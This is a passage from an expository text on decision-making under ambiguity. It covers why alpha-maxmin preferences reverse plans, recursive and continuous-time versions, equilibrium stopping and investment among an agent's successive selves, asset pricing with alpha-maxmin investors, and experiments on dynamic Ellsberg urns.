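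(1/6) · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/3

which means that δ must be at least 2/3.

The same game has another equilibrium, in which no self trusts the next and she takes s every time. An agent with a history of giving in may be unable to leave it, even if she wants to be resolute. The mechanism also fails when she faces only one urn, because she then has no later trust to protect. Where it does work, she bets on blue to avoid a future consequence, the loss of her own trust. She is then a sophisticated agent in a longer decision problem and can remain a consequentialist.

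## Why α-maxmin preferences reverse even on rectangular sets

A maxmin agent who knows what news to expect will follow her plans without needing to commit to them if her set of priors is rectangular. An α-maxmin agent, who also gives some weight to the best case, can reverse her plans even on a rectangular set whenever α lies strictly between 0 and 1.

### A bet in two stages

Suppose α is 1/2. The agent will first hear "up" or "down", and the probability p of "up" is between 0.2 and 0.8. After "down" she gets nothing. After "up" she chooses between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 with probability q, which is between 0.1 and 0.9. Any p can be combined with any q, so the set of priors is rectangular.

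| When | Option | Worst case | Best case | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | bet after "up" | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Start | sure 0.6 after "up" | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.30 |
| After "up" | bet | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After "up" | sure 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

She plans to bet, but after "up" she takes the sure payoff.

Rectangularity still works for each extreme separately. The worst case for the whole plan combines the worst cases of the two stages, and the best case combines the best ones. An agent with α = 1 therefore prefers the sure payoff both at the start (0.12 against 0.02) and after "up" (0.6 against 0.1). An agent with α = 0 prefers the bet both times. But the average of the worst and best products, 0.37, is not the product of the averages, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If p runs from p₁ to p₂ and q from q₁ to q₂, the gap for any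 α is

α(1 − α)(p₂ − p₁)(q₂ − q₁)

The reversal disappears if α is 0 or 1, or if the agent knows either probability exactly. In this example, the plan reverses for any α between 0.375 and about 0.71. For any other α strictly between 0 and 1, a different sure payoff would produce a reversal.

At the start, she values both plans as though she considered two scenarios equally likely: a good one with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, and a bad one with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1. Someone who actually believed this would, on hearing "up", raise the probability of the good scenario to 0.8, value the bet at 0.74 and carry out her plan. But the α-maxmin agent's weights describe her attitude to ambiguity, not her beliefs, so they stay equal after she hears "up", and she values the bet at only 0.50.

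She cannot avoid the conflict by switching to a weight that depends only on the news, because the weight she needs also depends on what "down" pays. If "down" pays 1 instead of 0, the plan to bet is initially worth 0.63 (the average of 0.28 and 0.98) and the plan to take 0.6 is worth 0.80, so she prefers the sure payoff from the beginning. Her initial ranking thus depends on a payoff that both plans share, which violates the sure-thing principle. To agree with her initial rankings of the bet and sure payoffs, her weight on the worst case after "up" would have to be 0.2 if "down" pays 0, and 0.8 if "down" pays 1.

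### Reversals in investment problems

Beissner, Lin and Riedel, in *Dynamically Consistent α-Maxmin Expected Utility* (2017, published in 2020), give an example in which the agent will change her mind whatever she learns. A price moves up or down twice, and at each move the probability of "up" is between 1/4 and 3/4. Asset X pays 8 if the moves are up and then down, 4 if they are down and then up, and nothing otherwise. Asset Y pays 4.1 if the first move is up and 2.2 if it is down. The value of α is again 1/2.

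- After a first move up, X is worth 4 and Y is worth 4.1.
- After a first move down, X is worth 2 and Y is worth 2.2.
- At the start, X is worth 3.25, the average of 1.25 and 5.25, and Y is worth 3.15.

She chooses X now, although she will prefer Y after either move.

The same reversal happens in continuous time. In their second example, a claim pays e^B after two years, where B is a random walk in continuous time whose drift is between −1 and 0 per year. After one year, the agent will exchange the claim for anything worth slightly more than 1.13 times the current e^B. At the start, she values keeping the claim at 1.54 but the planned exchange at about 1.27.

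Schröder (2011), in *Investment under ambiguity with the best and worst in mind*, ran into this difficulty when studying an entrepreneur who can pay a fixed cost for a project with an uncertain profit stream. His illustrative values are a cost of 10, a discount rate of 10%, and profits that grow by 5% a year on average with a volatility of 20%. If ambiguity means that average growth could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, a project that currently earns 1 a year is worth 14.3 in the worst case and 33.3 in the best.

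If the entrepreneur must invest now or never, his decision is clear for any α. At α = 1/2 the project is worth 23.8, compared with 20 without ambiguity, because faster growth adds more value than slower growth removes. He invests if current profits exceed 0.42, compared with 0.50 without ambiguity.

An entrepreneur who can wait must compare investing now with the value of deciding later, which the standard method computes backwards from later values. Schröder could use this method only for complete pessimism and complete optimism. A complete pessimist waits until profits reach 1.40, a complete optimist until 1.26, and an entrepreneur who perceives no ambiguity until 1.32. For intermediate α, today's value does not follow from tomorrow's values, and Schröder left the problem unsolved, as Huang and Yu point out. They treat a related stopping problem as a game between the agent's selves at different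 times.

### Mixing worst and best at every step

Beissner and colleagues restore consistency by changing the preference. Their recursive α-maxmin agent starts from the utility of the final payoff and works backwards:

Uₜ = α · min E[Uₜ₊₁] + (1 − α) · max E[Uₜ₊₁]

where the minimum and maximum range over her priors at time t. If one plan will be worth at least as much as another after every piece of news, both its lowest and its highest expected value today are at least as high, and so is any mixture of them. She therefore never reverses a ranking.

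In the two-stage example, the bet is worth 0.5 after "up" and so 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at the start. The sure payoff is worth 0.6 after "up" and 0.30 at the start. She now plans to take the sure payoff, and she takes it after "up". The first price example changes too, because X falls from 3.25 to 3, below Y's 3.15.

For maxmin with a rectangular set, working backwards gives the same value as evaluating the whole plan at once. Here it does not. Schröder explains the difference by expanding the repeated mixture into four terms. For the bet, these are the two extremes, 0.02 and 0.72, and two mixed products: a good first stage followed by a bad second one, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the opposite, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Their average is 0.25. The original α-maxmin formula leaves out the mixed products. (Schröder's derivation treats the two mixed products as equal, which they are not here, but his conclusion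 does not depend on it.)

*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) provides a test of whether working backwards can preserve the original valuation of whole plans. A valuation passes if some one-step rule can compute a plan's value today from its values after each piece of news. The paper calls the equation linking these values *generalized rectangularity*, because it extends Epstein and Schneider's condition beyond maxmin. α-maxmin fails the test in the two-stage example. The bet and a sure 0.5 are both worth 0.5 after "up" and nothing after "down", but at the start α-maxmin values the bet at 0.37 and the sure 0.5 at 0.25. Any one-step rule would give them the same value at the start, so no way of working backwards preserves the original valuation.

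The recursive agent also cares whether she hears the two results together or separately, even when she has nothing to decide. If she must take the bet, it is worth 0.37 to her when she will hear both results together and 0.25 when she will hear the first before the second. When "down" pays 1, she prefers to hear them separately, because the bet is then worth 0.75 instead of 0.63. In the terms used earlier, she has given up reduction. A recursive maxmin agent with the same rectangular set would be indifferent in both cases.

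According to *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (Fan, He and Wu, 2025), economists have used the recursive version to model lifetime saving and decisions with partly hidden information. Fan, He and Wu instead apply the original preference to the agent's whole consumption stream and look for strategies that no later self will depart from.

### The limit in continuous time

Beissner and colleagues prove that as the steps become shorter, the recursive value converges to the solution of a backward stochastic differential equation. An ordinary stochastic differential equation starts from a known present value and describes how random shocks move it from there. A backward one starts from the end. On the final date, the value U must equal the utility of the payoff, whatever that turns out to be, and the equation determines U on every earlier date. It also determines Z, which measures how strongly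 U responds to a shock. In this case the equation is

dU = −[α · min θZ + (1 − α) · max θZ] dt + Z dB

where B is the source of the shocks and θ is the drift that a prior gives to B. The term in square brackets is the adjustment for ambiguity. If it were zero, U would be ordinary expected utility under the reference prior, the one with no drift.

Suppose that θ can be anything from −κ to κ, so that κ measures the amount of ambiguity. The smallest value of θZ is −κ|Z| and the largest is κ|Z|, so the term in brackets becomes

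−ακ|Z| + (1 − α)κ|Z| = (1 − 2α)κ|Z|

At α = 1 this is −κ|Z|, the recursive maxmin case. At α = 1/2 it is zero, so the agent maximises expected utility under the reference prior however large κ is, and her choices do not reveal how much ambiguity she perceives.

For α above 1/2, she makes the same choices as a maxmin agent whose drift ranges from −(2α − 1)κ to (2α − 1)κ. For example, if α = 0.75 and κ = 0.4, she chooses like a maxmin agent with κ = 0.2. If the range of θ is not centred on zero, its midpoint replaces the reference drift.

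With a single source of shocks and an interval of drifts, an observer can recover only the product (2α − 1)κ, not α and κ separately. Beissner and colleagues nevertheless say that their continuous-time model still separates ambiguity from the agent's attitude to it. Prices in their model also depend on α and κ only through this product. The ambiguity premium, the extra return investors require for holding an ambiguous asset, is (2α − 1)κ times the asset's volatility when the asset pays off in good times. With a volatility of 20% and κ = 0.3, the premium is 6 percentage points at α = 1, 3 points at α = 0.75 and zero at α = 1/2. A maxmin investor (α = 1) with κ = 0.15 would also require 3 points.

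In this setting, then, recursive maxmin can already describe any preferences that an α above 1/2 produces. The same is true in discrete time when there are only two possible pieces of news at each step. The recursive agent with α = 1/2 values the two-stage bet as though she were sure that p and q were both 1/2. With three or more possible pieces of news at each step, the equivalence can fail because the set of priors may not be symmetric around any point.

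### What choices reveal about α and the set of priors

Separating α from the set of priors is difficult even for a single choice. An agent with α = 2/3 and the full set of urn priors values every bet the same way as a maxmin agent whose probability of blue ranges only from 2/9 to 4/9. This equivalence explains the problem with the 2004 axioms for α-maxmin.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci derived the set of priors from the part of the agent's ranking that never changes when she mixes both options with a third. For the agent with α = 2/3, this set is the narrow range, 2/9 to 4/9. Their axioms require the α-maxmin formula to hold with that set, but only α = 1 then reproduces her choices. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) proved in *The α-MEU model* that with finitely many states the axioms never hold for an α strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out this way of deriving the set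 from choices.

Hartmann's *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (2021) gives axioms that work for any α except 1/2, but α has to be fixed in advance. The axioms compare pairs of acts that hedge each other perfectly, such as a bet on blue and a bet against it. Suppose an agent values the first at 2/9 and the second at 5/9. An observer who assumes that α is 2/3 will infer that the urn might hold no blue balls, while one who assumes that α is 1 will infer that blue has a probability of at least 2/9.

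Hartmann also proves that the values of α that fit a given preference always form a closed interval. For this agent, the interval runs from 2/3 to 1. Lower values of α require a wider set of priors, and at 2/3 the set includes a prior under which the urn has no blue balls, so it cannot get wider.

This ambiguity about the agent's parameters matters in practice when news arrives. In *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021) use a three-state example to show that prior-by-prior updating can produce two different later preferences from the same initial one. After "not green", the urn bets have the following values.

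| Description of the agent | Bet on amber | Bet on blue |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, probability of blue from 2/9 to 4/9 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| α = 2/3, probability of blue from 0 to 2/3 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The two descriptions imply the same choices at the start. After the news, an agent who fits the first prefers a sure 0.5 to a bet on amber, while one who fits the second prefers the bet. A modeller therefore cannot predict from the agent's initial choices alone whether she will reverse her plan.

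Frick and colleagues solve this by using a second ranking, which contains only the comparisons the agent considers uncontroversial, meaning that every prior in her set agrees on them. This ranking leaves many pairs undecided, and the α-maxmin ranking describes what she does when she has to choose anyway. The second ranking distinguishes the two descriptions in the table. An agent whose priors all give blue a probability of at least 2/9 considers a bet on blue uncontroversially better than a sure 0.1, whereas one who allows that there may be no blue balls does not.

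Their main axiom, security-potential dominance, connects the rankings by comparing each act with sure payoffs. An act f is more secure than g if f uncontroversially beats every sure payoff that g does. It has more potential if every sure payoff that uncontroversially beats f also uncontroversially beats g. The axiom requires the agent to choose f if f is more secure and has more potential. This axiom and standard conditions on each ranking hold exactly when she uses the α-maxmin formula with the same set of priors that generates her uncontroversial comparisons. The set is then unique, and so is α unless there is no ambiguity.

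The drawback is that an observer needs evidence beyond ordinary choices. Frick and colleagues suggest charging a small fee for the option to revise a choice later, reasoning that people will not pay for this option when they consider the choice uncontroversial.

A version of the axiom for choices after news characterises prior-by-prior updating. It requires the agent to use the updated set of priors but allows her α to change, so she might, for instance, become more cautious after a surprise. Keeping α constant requires a further condition. The reversals remain whether or not α can change. In the two-stage example, the α she would need after "up" depends on what "down" would have paid, and the updating rule satisfies consequentialism, which rules out that dependence. But prior-by-prior updating preserves the comparisons on which all her priors agree, and the α-maxmin ranking follows them,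 so she reverses only choices on which her priors disagree.

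## Equilibrium stopping and investment under α-maxmin

An α-maxmin agent who keeps her original preference and cannot commit needs a strategy that her later selves will carry out. Huang and Yu give a general method for finding such a strategy in stopping problems.

### Finding an equilibrium by iteration

Suppose the agent watches a price that moves continuously and at random. She can stop once, and if she stops at price x she gets g(x). Her stopping region R is the set of prices at which she stops. If her later selves will use R, the self who now sees price x can either stop and get g(x) or continue. If she continues, a later self will stop at the time ρ when the price next enters R. Continuing is therefore worth

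J(x, R) = α · min E[e^(−rρ) g(X_ρ)] + (1 − α) · max E[e^(−rρ) g(X_ρ)]

where r is the discount rate, X_ρ is the price at time ρ, and the minimum and maximum range over the priors she holds at x.

If every self responds to R in this way, the result is a new region, Θ(R). It contains

- every price at which g(x) is greater than J(x, R);
- every price in R at which the two are equal, because an indifferent self has no reason to depart from R.

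The region R is an equilibrium if it is a fixed point of the operator Θ, meaning Θ(R) = R. To find one, the agent can start from any region and apply Θ repeatedly.

Huang and Yu prove that this procedure always leads to an equilibrium when there is a single price whose drift and volatility are uncertain. A price that starts in R returns to R immediately, so a self who sees a price in R gets g(x) whether she stops or continues, and she follows R. Each application of Θ can therefore only add prices, and the regions grow towards a limit. Showing that the limit is an equilibrium is harder, because the expected payoffs must converge at a common rate under all the priors. Huang and Yu assume that the payoff is continuous, that its discounted value vanishes in the long run, and that there is a common bound on how drift and volatility vary with the price. The set of priors need not be rectangular.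 The proof does not extend to several prices, because a path in two or more dimensions may never return to the point it left.

The instant return to R also makes "always stop" an equilibrium for any payoff, as in the Wald problem. Auster, Che and Mierendorff added conditions to rule out that strategy, but Huang and Yu keep it and look for the best equilibrium.

### An option to sell

Suppose a firm has the right to sell a plant for K = 100 at any time, and the plant's market price is now 100. The discount rate is 5% a year, and the price grows at the same rate on average, as standard option pricing assumes. The manager knows only that the price's volatility is constant and between 20% and 40% a year.

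Consider the plan to sell when the price has fallen to a. Under a prior with volatility σ, the expected discount factor from price x is (a/x)^m, where m = 2r/σ². The exponent m is 2.5 at 20% volatility and 0.625 at 40%. A more volatile price tends to reach a sooner, so 40% is the best case and 20% the worst. The plan is worth

W(x, a) = (100 − a) · [ α(a/x)^2.5 + (1 − α)(a/x)^0.625 ]

to the manager at price x, while selling at once is worth 100 − x. If later selves will sell at a or below, a self who sees a price just above a is willing to wait only if W falls more slowly than 100 − x as x rises. This is the case when a is at least

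a* = 100 · M/(1 + M), where M = 2.5α + 0.625(1 − α)

| α | M | a* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 71.4 |
| 1/2 | 1.5625 | 61.0 |
| 0 | 0.625 | 38.5 |

When α is 1, only one exponent matters, and the manager behaves like someone who is sure that volatility is 20%. When α is 0, only the other matters, and she behaves as if sure that it is 40%. In between, a* rises with α. Huang and Yu explain that an ambiguity-averse agent is eager to stop because stopping takes her out of the ambiguous environment. This fits Auster and Kellner's timing problems, where an agent who knows what she will get by stopping tends to stop early. A manager who is sure that volatility is 30% sells at 52.6, and an α-maxmin manager does the same only if α is about 0.26, so α = 1/2 is not a neutral value here.

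Now let α be 1/2 and suppose that she can commit to a threshold. The one she prefers depends on the current price.

| Current price | Best threshold to commit to |
|---|---|
| 150 | 44.4 |
| 100 | 50.9 |
| 80 | 55.6 |
| 70 | 58.4 |
| 61 | 61 (sell now) |

At a price of 100, the plan to sell at 51 is worth 20.6 and the plan to sell at 61 is worth 20.0. But once the price falls to 61, the agent would rather take 39 immediately than wait for the price to reach 51, because waiting is then worth about 37.6.

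At price x, the best threshold a satisfies a/(100 − a) = m̄, where m̄ is an average of 2.5 and 0.625 with weights proportional to α(a/x)^2.5 and (1 − α)(a/x)^0.625. When the price is far above the threshold, the worst case contributes little to the plan's value, because at low volatility the sale is far off and heavily discounted. At a price of 100, the worst case gets only 22% of the weight, so she plans almost as an optimist would. As the price approaches the threshold, both discount factors approach 1 and the weights approach α and 1 − α. The preferred threshold therefore rises as the price falls, until price and threshold meet at a*.

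A naive manager also sells at 61, because until the price falls to 61 she always finds a lower threshold that looks better than selling now. Foresight would not help her in this example, and being unable to commit costs her 0.65, about 3% of the option's value.

If volatility is constant, the manager can soon work it out from the size of the fluctuations in a continuously moving price, and prior-by-prior updating would leave her with a single value. This conflicts with the model, in which every self starts again with the full range from 20% to 40%. The natural remedy is to let volatility change at any time within that range, so that she cannot infer future volatility from past fluctuations. The numbers above stay the same, because constant volatility of 40% is still the best case for a plan of this kind and constant volatility of 20% is still the worst.

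### Which equilibrium will the selves play?

Any threshold from a* up to 100 gives an equilibrium. With α = 1/2, if all later selves will sell whenever the price is 80 or below, a self who sees a higher price prefers to wait for 80. A self who sees a lower price cannot gain by continuing, since the next self will sell immediately. Iteration from different starting points therefore leads to different equilibria.

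| Starting plan | Equilibrium reached | Value from a price of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| never sell | sell at any price below 100 | 0 |
| sell at 51 or below | sell at about 66.9 or below | 18.9 |
| sell at 61 or below | the same | 20.0 |
| sell at 80 or below | the same | 14.4 |

The second row starts from the plan the manager would like to commit to. Selves who see prices between 51 and 66.9 would rather sell than wait for 51, so one application of Θ adds all those prices to the stopping region. Every self who sees a higher price is then content to wait for 66.9, so the iteration stops there and does not reach the better equilibrium at 61. Huang and Yu prove that iteration can find every equilibrium, but an equilibrium is trivially the limit of an iteration that starts from it, so the theorem does not help the agent find a good one.

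Huang and Yu therefore add a criterion, calling an equilibrium optimal if, at every price, it is worth at least as much as any other equilibrium. In the option problem, selling at a* or below is optimal in this sense if the price does not fall on average under any prior. Compared with selling at a higher threshold a or below, waiting for a* is worth more at prices between a* and a, where the alternative is to sell at once. At prices above a, the value of waiting falls as the threshold rises above a*. All the selves agree on this ranking, so they would plausibly settle on the optimal equilibrium if they could coordinate. In other problems, however, no equilibrium meets the criterion.

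Suppose the agent can sell an asset at its market price, so g(x) = x. The discount rate is again 5%, volatility is between 20% and 40%, and the price's average growth rate is between 5.5% and 6.5% a year. At a price of 100 with α = 1/2, waiting to sell at 200 is worth 108 and waiting to sell at 400 is worth 117. Every threshold is an equilibrium, and raising the threshold always benefits a self who sees a price below it. But never selling is worth nothing, because the discounted price eventually shrinks to zero under every prior. Huang and Yu prove that there is no optimal equilibrium whenever the lowest growth rate exceeds r and the highest is below r + σ²/2 for the smallest volatility σ. An agent with a single prior that satisfies these inequalities has no best threshold either, so ambiguity is not the cause.

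In the option problem, the equilibrium stopping region may have two parts when some priors have the price falling on average. In one of Huang and Yu's numerical examples, an agent with α = 0.9 can sell for 10, and the price is expected to fall at a rate of between 2 and 8 per year. Selling when the price is at most 0.93 or at least 5 is an equilibrium. A self who sees a price of 6 then sells for a gain of 4, although waiting for 0.93 would be worth about 7.7 to her. At prices above 10, the agent gives the option up for nothing. No self can do better by deviating alone, because the next self will stop anyway.

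The same example also has one-sided equilibria, and some pairs of equilibria cannot be ranked because one is better at low prices and the other at high prices. Huang and Yu leave open whether a* still gives the best equilibrium in this case. They also leave out randomised policies, which mattered in the Wald problem.

### Deviations over a short period

Selling at 80 survives as an equilibrium only because a self who continues does so for an instant. An investor who adjusts her portfolio continuously raises the same difficulty, and the usual remedy, as in the Wald problem, is to let each self control her actions for a short period ε. Let û be the proposed strategy, and let u^(ε,a) be the strategy that uses a from time t to t + ε and û afterwards. If J(t, x; u) is the value of strategy u to the self at time t with wealth x, then û is an intrapersonal equilibrium if, for every t, x and a,

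limsup (as ε → 0) of [ J(t, x; u^(ε,a)) − J(t, x; û) ] / ε ≤ 0

He and Zhou credit the first formal version of this definition to Ivar Ekeland and Ali Lazrak, who used it for problems without randomness. Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci extended it to problems with randomness. Both values approach the same number as the period shrinks, so the condition divides their difference by ε to measure the rate of gain.

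A deviation can raise the agent's value even when the rate of gain is zero. If a deviation over a period ε raises the value by ε², the gain divided by ε is ε, which goes to zero. The strategy therefore meets the condition above, even though every such deviation, however short, makes the agent better off. Researchers now call strategies that meet this condition weak equilibria. A strong equilibrium requires some ε₀ > 0 such that no deviation shorter than ε₀ raises the value.

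Strong equilibria may not exist. According to He and Zhou, Xue Dong He and Zhaoli Jiang proved that there are none in three well-known models of portfolio choice and consumption. He and Jiang proposed an intermediate notion, the regular equilibrium, which exists in all three. It matters for a strong equilibrium, but not for a weak one, whether the deviating self may use any strategy during the short period or only a constant action.

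*Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (2025) shows that the answer can also depend on how later selves react. A closed-loop strategy tells each self what to do in the current state, so a deviation that changes the investor's wealth may change what later selves do. An open-loop strategy fixes the later actions for each course of events in the market, regardless of her wealth. Both approaches lead to the same investments here. An open-loop deviation always causes a strict loss, but a closed-loop deviation is guaranteed to do so only if the interest rate is large enough.

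The same test applies to the option problem. Suppose again that α is 1/2, and that a self at the threshold can wait 0.01 years, a little under four days, before her later selves return to the policy.

| Threshold | Sell now | Wait, volatility 20% | Wait, volatility 40% | α-maxmin value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20.00 | 20.22 | 21.05 | 20.63 |
| 61.0 | 39.02 | 38.71 | 39.58 | 39.15 |

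The self at 80 gains from waiting, as expected, but so does the self at 61, so even the best equilibrium fails. A more volatile price moves further from the threshold over a given period, so waiting gains more in the best case than it loses in the worst. For a short wait of length ε, the gain is proportional to the square root of ε, which is much larger than ε, so it violates the weak condition as well as the strong one. Thresholds below 61 also fail, because selves who see slightly higher prices would sell at once. With this set of priors, no simple threshold remains an equilibrium when a self can commit to a short wait.

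Huang and Yu mention a result by Erhan Bayraktar and colleagues that an optimal equilibrium is always strong when the price jumps between separate levels. They describe the extension to continuously moving prices as an open problem. The calculation above indicates that the extension does not hold when volatility is ambiguous and α is 1/2.

### How much to invest

Li, Luo and Xiong (2019) study portfolio choice by an α-maxmin investor. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Investment Strategy for α-Robust Utility Maximization Problem*, consider such an investor with power utility who is uncertain about the expected return on a risky asset. They characterise the plan she would commit to, the open-loop equilibrium and the closed-loop equilibrium. All three strategies are implicit, meaning that the investment appears on both sides of an equation.

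In one example, an investor cares about her wealth at retirement and has relative risk aversion γ = 5. Stocks have a volatility of 20%, and their expected return exceeds the safe rate by between 2 and 10 percentage points. If she were sure that the excess return was m, she would always hold the share m/(γσ²) = m/0.2 of her wealth in stocks. This share is 10% for an investor with α = 1, who acts as if m were 2 points, and 50% for one with α = 0, who acts as if m were 10 points.

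For α = 1/2, a closed-loop equilibrium has the same form, but m is now a weighted average of 0.02 and 0.10. The weight on the low return is proportional to α · w, and the weight on the high return to 1 − α, where

w = e^((γ − 1) · 0.08 · Y)

and Y is the sum of the shares that later selves will hold, counted year by year. The factor w arises because low returns would leave her poorer at retirement, when extra money would be worth more to her. Her investment today thus depends on her later selves' investments, and she has to work backwards from retirement.

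| Years to retirement | Share in stocks, equilibrium | Constant share she would now commit to |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| 10 | 22.2% | 23.0% |
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

With 30 years to go, she would like to fix her share at 16.7% until retirement. Ten years before retirement she would want 23.0%, because there is less time for a gap to grow between her wealth under the low return and under the high one, and she gives the low return less extra weight. In equilibrium she holds slightly less than she would commit to, because she expects her later selves to hold more. The equilibrium share rises with age, contrary to the usual advice to move out of stocks as retirement approaches.

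With logarithmic utility, γ = 1 and w is always 1, so the weights stay at α and 1 − α, and the agent's selves do not conflict.

Each self in this example has a single best share, given what later selves do, but this is not true of every investment problem. He and Zhou report that theorists have proved uniqueness mainly for cases where the agent's actions do not affect volatility, whereas holding more stocks makes wealth more volatile. *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion* (2025) selects among several equilibria using an optimality criterion, as Huang and Yu do. It identifies only one earlier paper that does this for a control problem, where the agent acts continuously, and three that do it for stopping problems.

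### Prices when everyone is an α-maxmin investor

Fan and colleagues ask what prices would make an α-maxmin investor willing to hold all the assets in the economy. In their model, a representative agent receives all the income, partly as dividends and partly as wages, and can trade stocks, claims on future wages and a safe asset. Her benchmark model has consumption growing at μ with volatility σ, but she allows for any growth rate between μ − κσ and μ + κσ. Two standard methods for deriving prices fail because they assume that the agent's strategy is optimal by her own preferences. Fan and colleagues instead look for prices at which consuming all the income and holding all the assets is a weak intrapersonal equilibrium.

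They prove that exactly one set of prices does this, provided that the agent cannot put more than her whole wealth into the safe asset and that the total value of stocks and wage claims stays proportional to consumption. (The theorem also assumes that discounting is strong enough.) These are the prices that would arise if the agent were certain that consumption grows at μ + θ*σ, where

θ* = κ · [ (1 − α)/δ₊ − α/δ₋ ] / [ (1 − α)/δ₊ + α/δ₋ ]

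Here δ₊ and δ₋ are the fractions of her wealth that she would consume each year if she were sure of the highest and the lowest growth rate, respectively. For γ above 1, δ₋ is smaller than δ₊, which gives the pessimistic case extra weight, as w did for the retirement saver.

Fan and colleagues estimate μ at 2.31% and σ at 2.86% from US data for 1933 to 2022. They set κ to 0.2, which roughly matches a 95% confidence interval for average growth. With γ = 5 and their discount rate of 9.84%, the formulas give these results.

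| α | θ* | Growth rate she acts on | Change in the safe rate, percentage points | Direct addition to the stock premium, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −0.025 | 2.24% | −0.4 | 0.07 |
| 3/4 | −0.118 | 1.97% | −1.7 | 0.34 |
| 1 | −0.200 | 1.74% | −2.9 | 0.57 |

The agent is slightly pessimistic even when α is 1/2, whereas ambiguity has no effect at that value in Beissner, Lin and Riedel's recursive model. The two approaches agree when γ is 1, because δ₊ and δ₋ are then equal and θ* is (1 − 2α)κ.

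More ambiguity can make her less pessimistic. If γ is above 1 and α is between 0 and 1/2, θ* first rises with κ and then falls, because the extra weight on the pessimistic case grows as the range widens.

When γ is above 1 and α is at least 1/2, which Fan and colleagues regard as the realistic case, greater ambiguity or greater aversion to it lowers the safe interest rate and raises stock prices. A pessimistic investor expects a poorer future and wants to save more, but the economy as a whole cannot save more, so prices rise until she is content to hold the existing assets. The stock premium, the extra return that stocks earn over the safe asset, also rises in their calculations.

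However, ambiguity has only a small effect on the premium. Its direct contribution is −θ*σ, which is little more than half a percentage point even for a maxmin agent because consumption is so stable. The premium is 3.9% in the data that Fan and colleagues try to match. Without ambiguity, their model matches this premium only with a γ of about 36. The required γ falls to about 30 at θ* = −0.2, and is still about 20 at θ* = −0.6, which is three times the pessimism that their confidence interval allows. Most estimates of γ from experiments and markets lie between 1 and 10.

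The model does worse on stock volatility, which is 4.4% a year in every version, against 18% in the data. For a given γ above 1, ambiguity aversion reduces volatility slightly. Fan and colleagues conclude that adding ambiguity to expected utility is not enough to match the data.

The agent also never learns. She allows for the same range of growth rates after a century of data as at the start, even though the choice of κ is based on a confidence interval, which would narrow with more data.

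## What people do in experiments

Several experiments test whether people who dislike ambiguity reverse their plans. Few can show whether people foresee the reversal, which distinguishes a sophisticated agent from a naive one. Most subjects are students playing for a few euros.

### Do people reverse their plans?

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (published in 2012), tested 90 subjects in Mannheim on a version of the urn tree without the safe option. A bucket held 10 yellow balls, corresponding to amber in the tree, and 20 balls that were blue or green. Each subject answered four questions on one sheet. The first two were Ellsberg's choices, one between betting on yellow and betting on blue, the other between betting on yellow or green and betting on blue or green. The last two repeated these choices on the condition that the ball was not green. Each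 winning bet paid €4.

A subject is dynamically consistent in this test if her later choices match her earlier ones. She is consequentialist if she picks the same colour in both later questions, because the prize on green no longer matters. A subject who dislikes ambiguity cannot be both. The counts below exclude six subjects who reported no real preference in at least one question.

| Attitude in Ellsberg's questions | Both | Consequentialist only | Dynamically consistent only | Neither |
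|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse (46) | – | 35 | 6 | 5 |
| Neutral (32) | 21 | 3 | – | 8 |
| Seeking (6) | – | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In total, 77% of subjects were consequentialist and 32% were dynamically consistent. A subject who answered the later questions at random would be consequentialist half the time and dynamically consistent a quarter of the time. Chance does not explain the result, however, because among the 52 subjects who were not ambiguity-neutral, 79% were consequentialist and only 12% were dynamically consistent. Of the 35 ambiguity-averse consequentialists, 83% bet on yellow after "not green", as prior-by-prior updating predicts, whereas maximum-likelihood updating predicts blue.

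The design does favour consequentialism in another way. Subjects only imagined the news, and if the ball drawn for a later question was green, the experimenters drew again until it was not. Subjects had no chance of winning on green in those questions, so even someone who agrees with Machina that past risks still matter had no past risk to consider.

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2021), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues gave 157 subjects in Rotterdam real information. A bag held 200 numbered cards, 66 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The odd-numbered and even-numbered cards had the same mix of colours.

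1. Each subject named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Choosing blue for one and yellow for the other is a hedge, because 67 of the 200 cards win whatever the mix. Choosing red for both wins on 66.
2. The subjects learned whether the card was odd or even, and the hedge disappeared.
3. They chose a colour again.

The prize was €10, and each subject held a sealed envelope containing the one question that would count for her. Two earlier questions about a separate bag measured her attitude to ambiguity. Her bet on a single colour from that bag also tested whether she was a consequentialist, since a consequentialist should make the same kind of bet after the news.

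Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Over the whole sample, 66% were dynamically consistent, but this figure overstates consistency because it includes many of the 43 subjects who chose red for both odd and even and so had no hedge to abandon. The 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who did hedge are more informative. After the news, 17 of them switched to red and only four kept to their plan. Among the ambiguity-neutral subjects who hedged, only two switched to red.

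If choosing red for both does not count as consistent, the share of consistent subjects falls to 39%, and to 18% among ambiguity-averse subjects. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that these figures are close to the 32% and 14.5% in the published version of the Mannheim study. So real and imagined news produce much the same behaviour, although a wrong choice in Rotterdam cost only about five cents.

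Both experiments are evidence against resolute choice as a description of most ambiguity-averse people. They provide little evidence about foresight, since the Rotterdam subjects did not know that they would choose a second time.

### Which choices separate the types?

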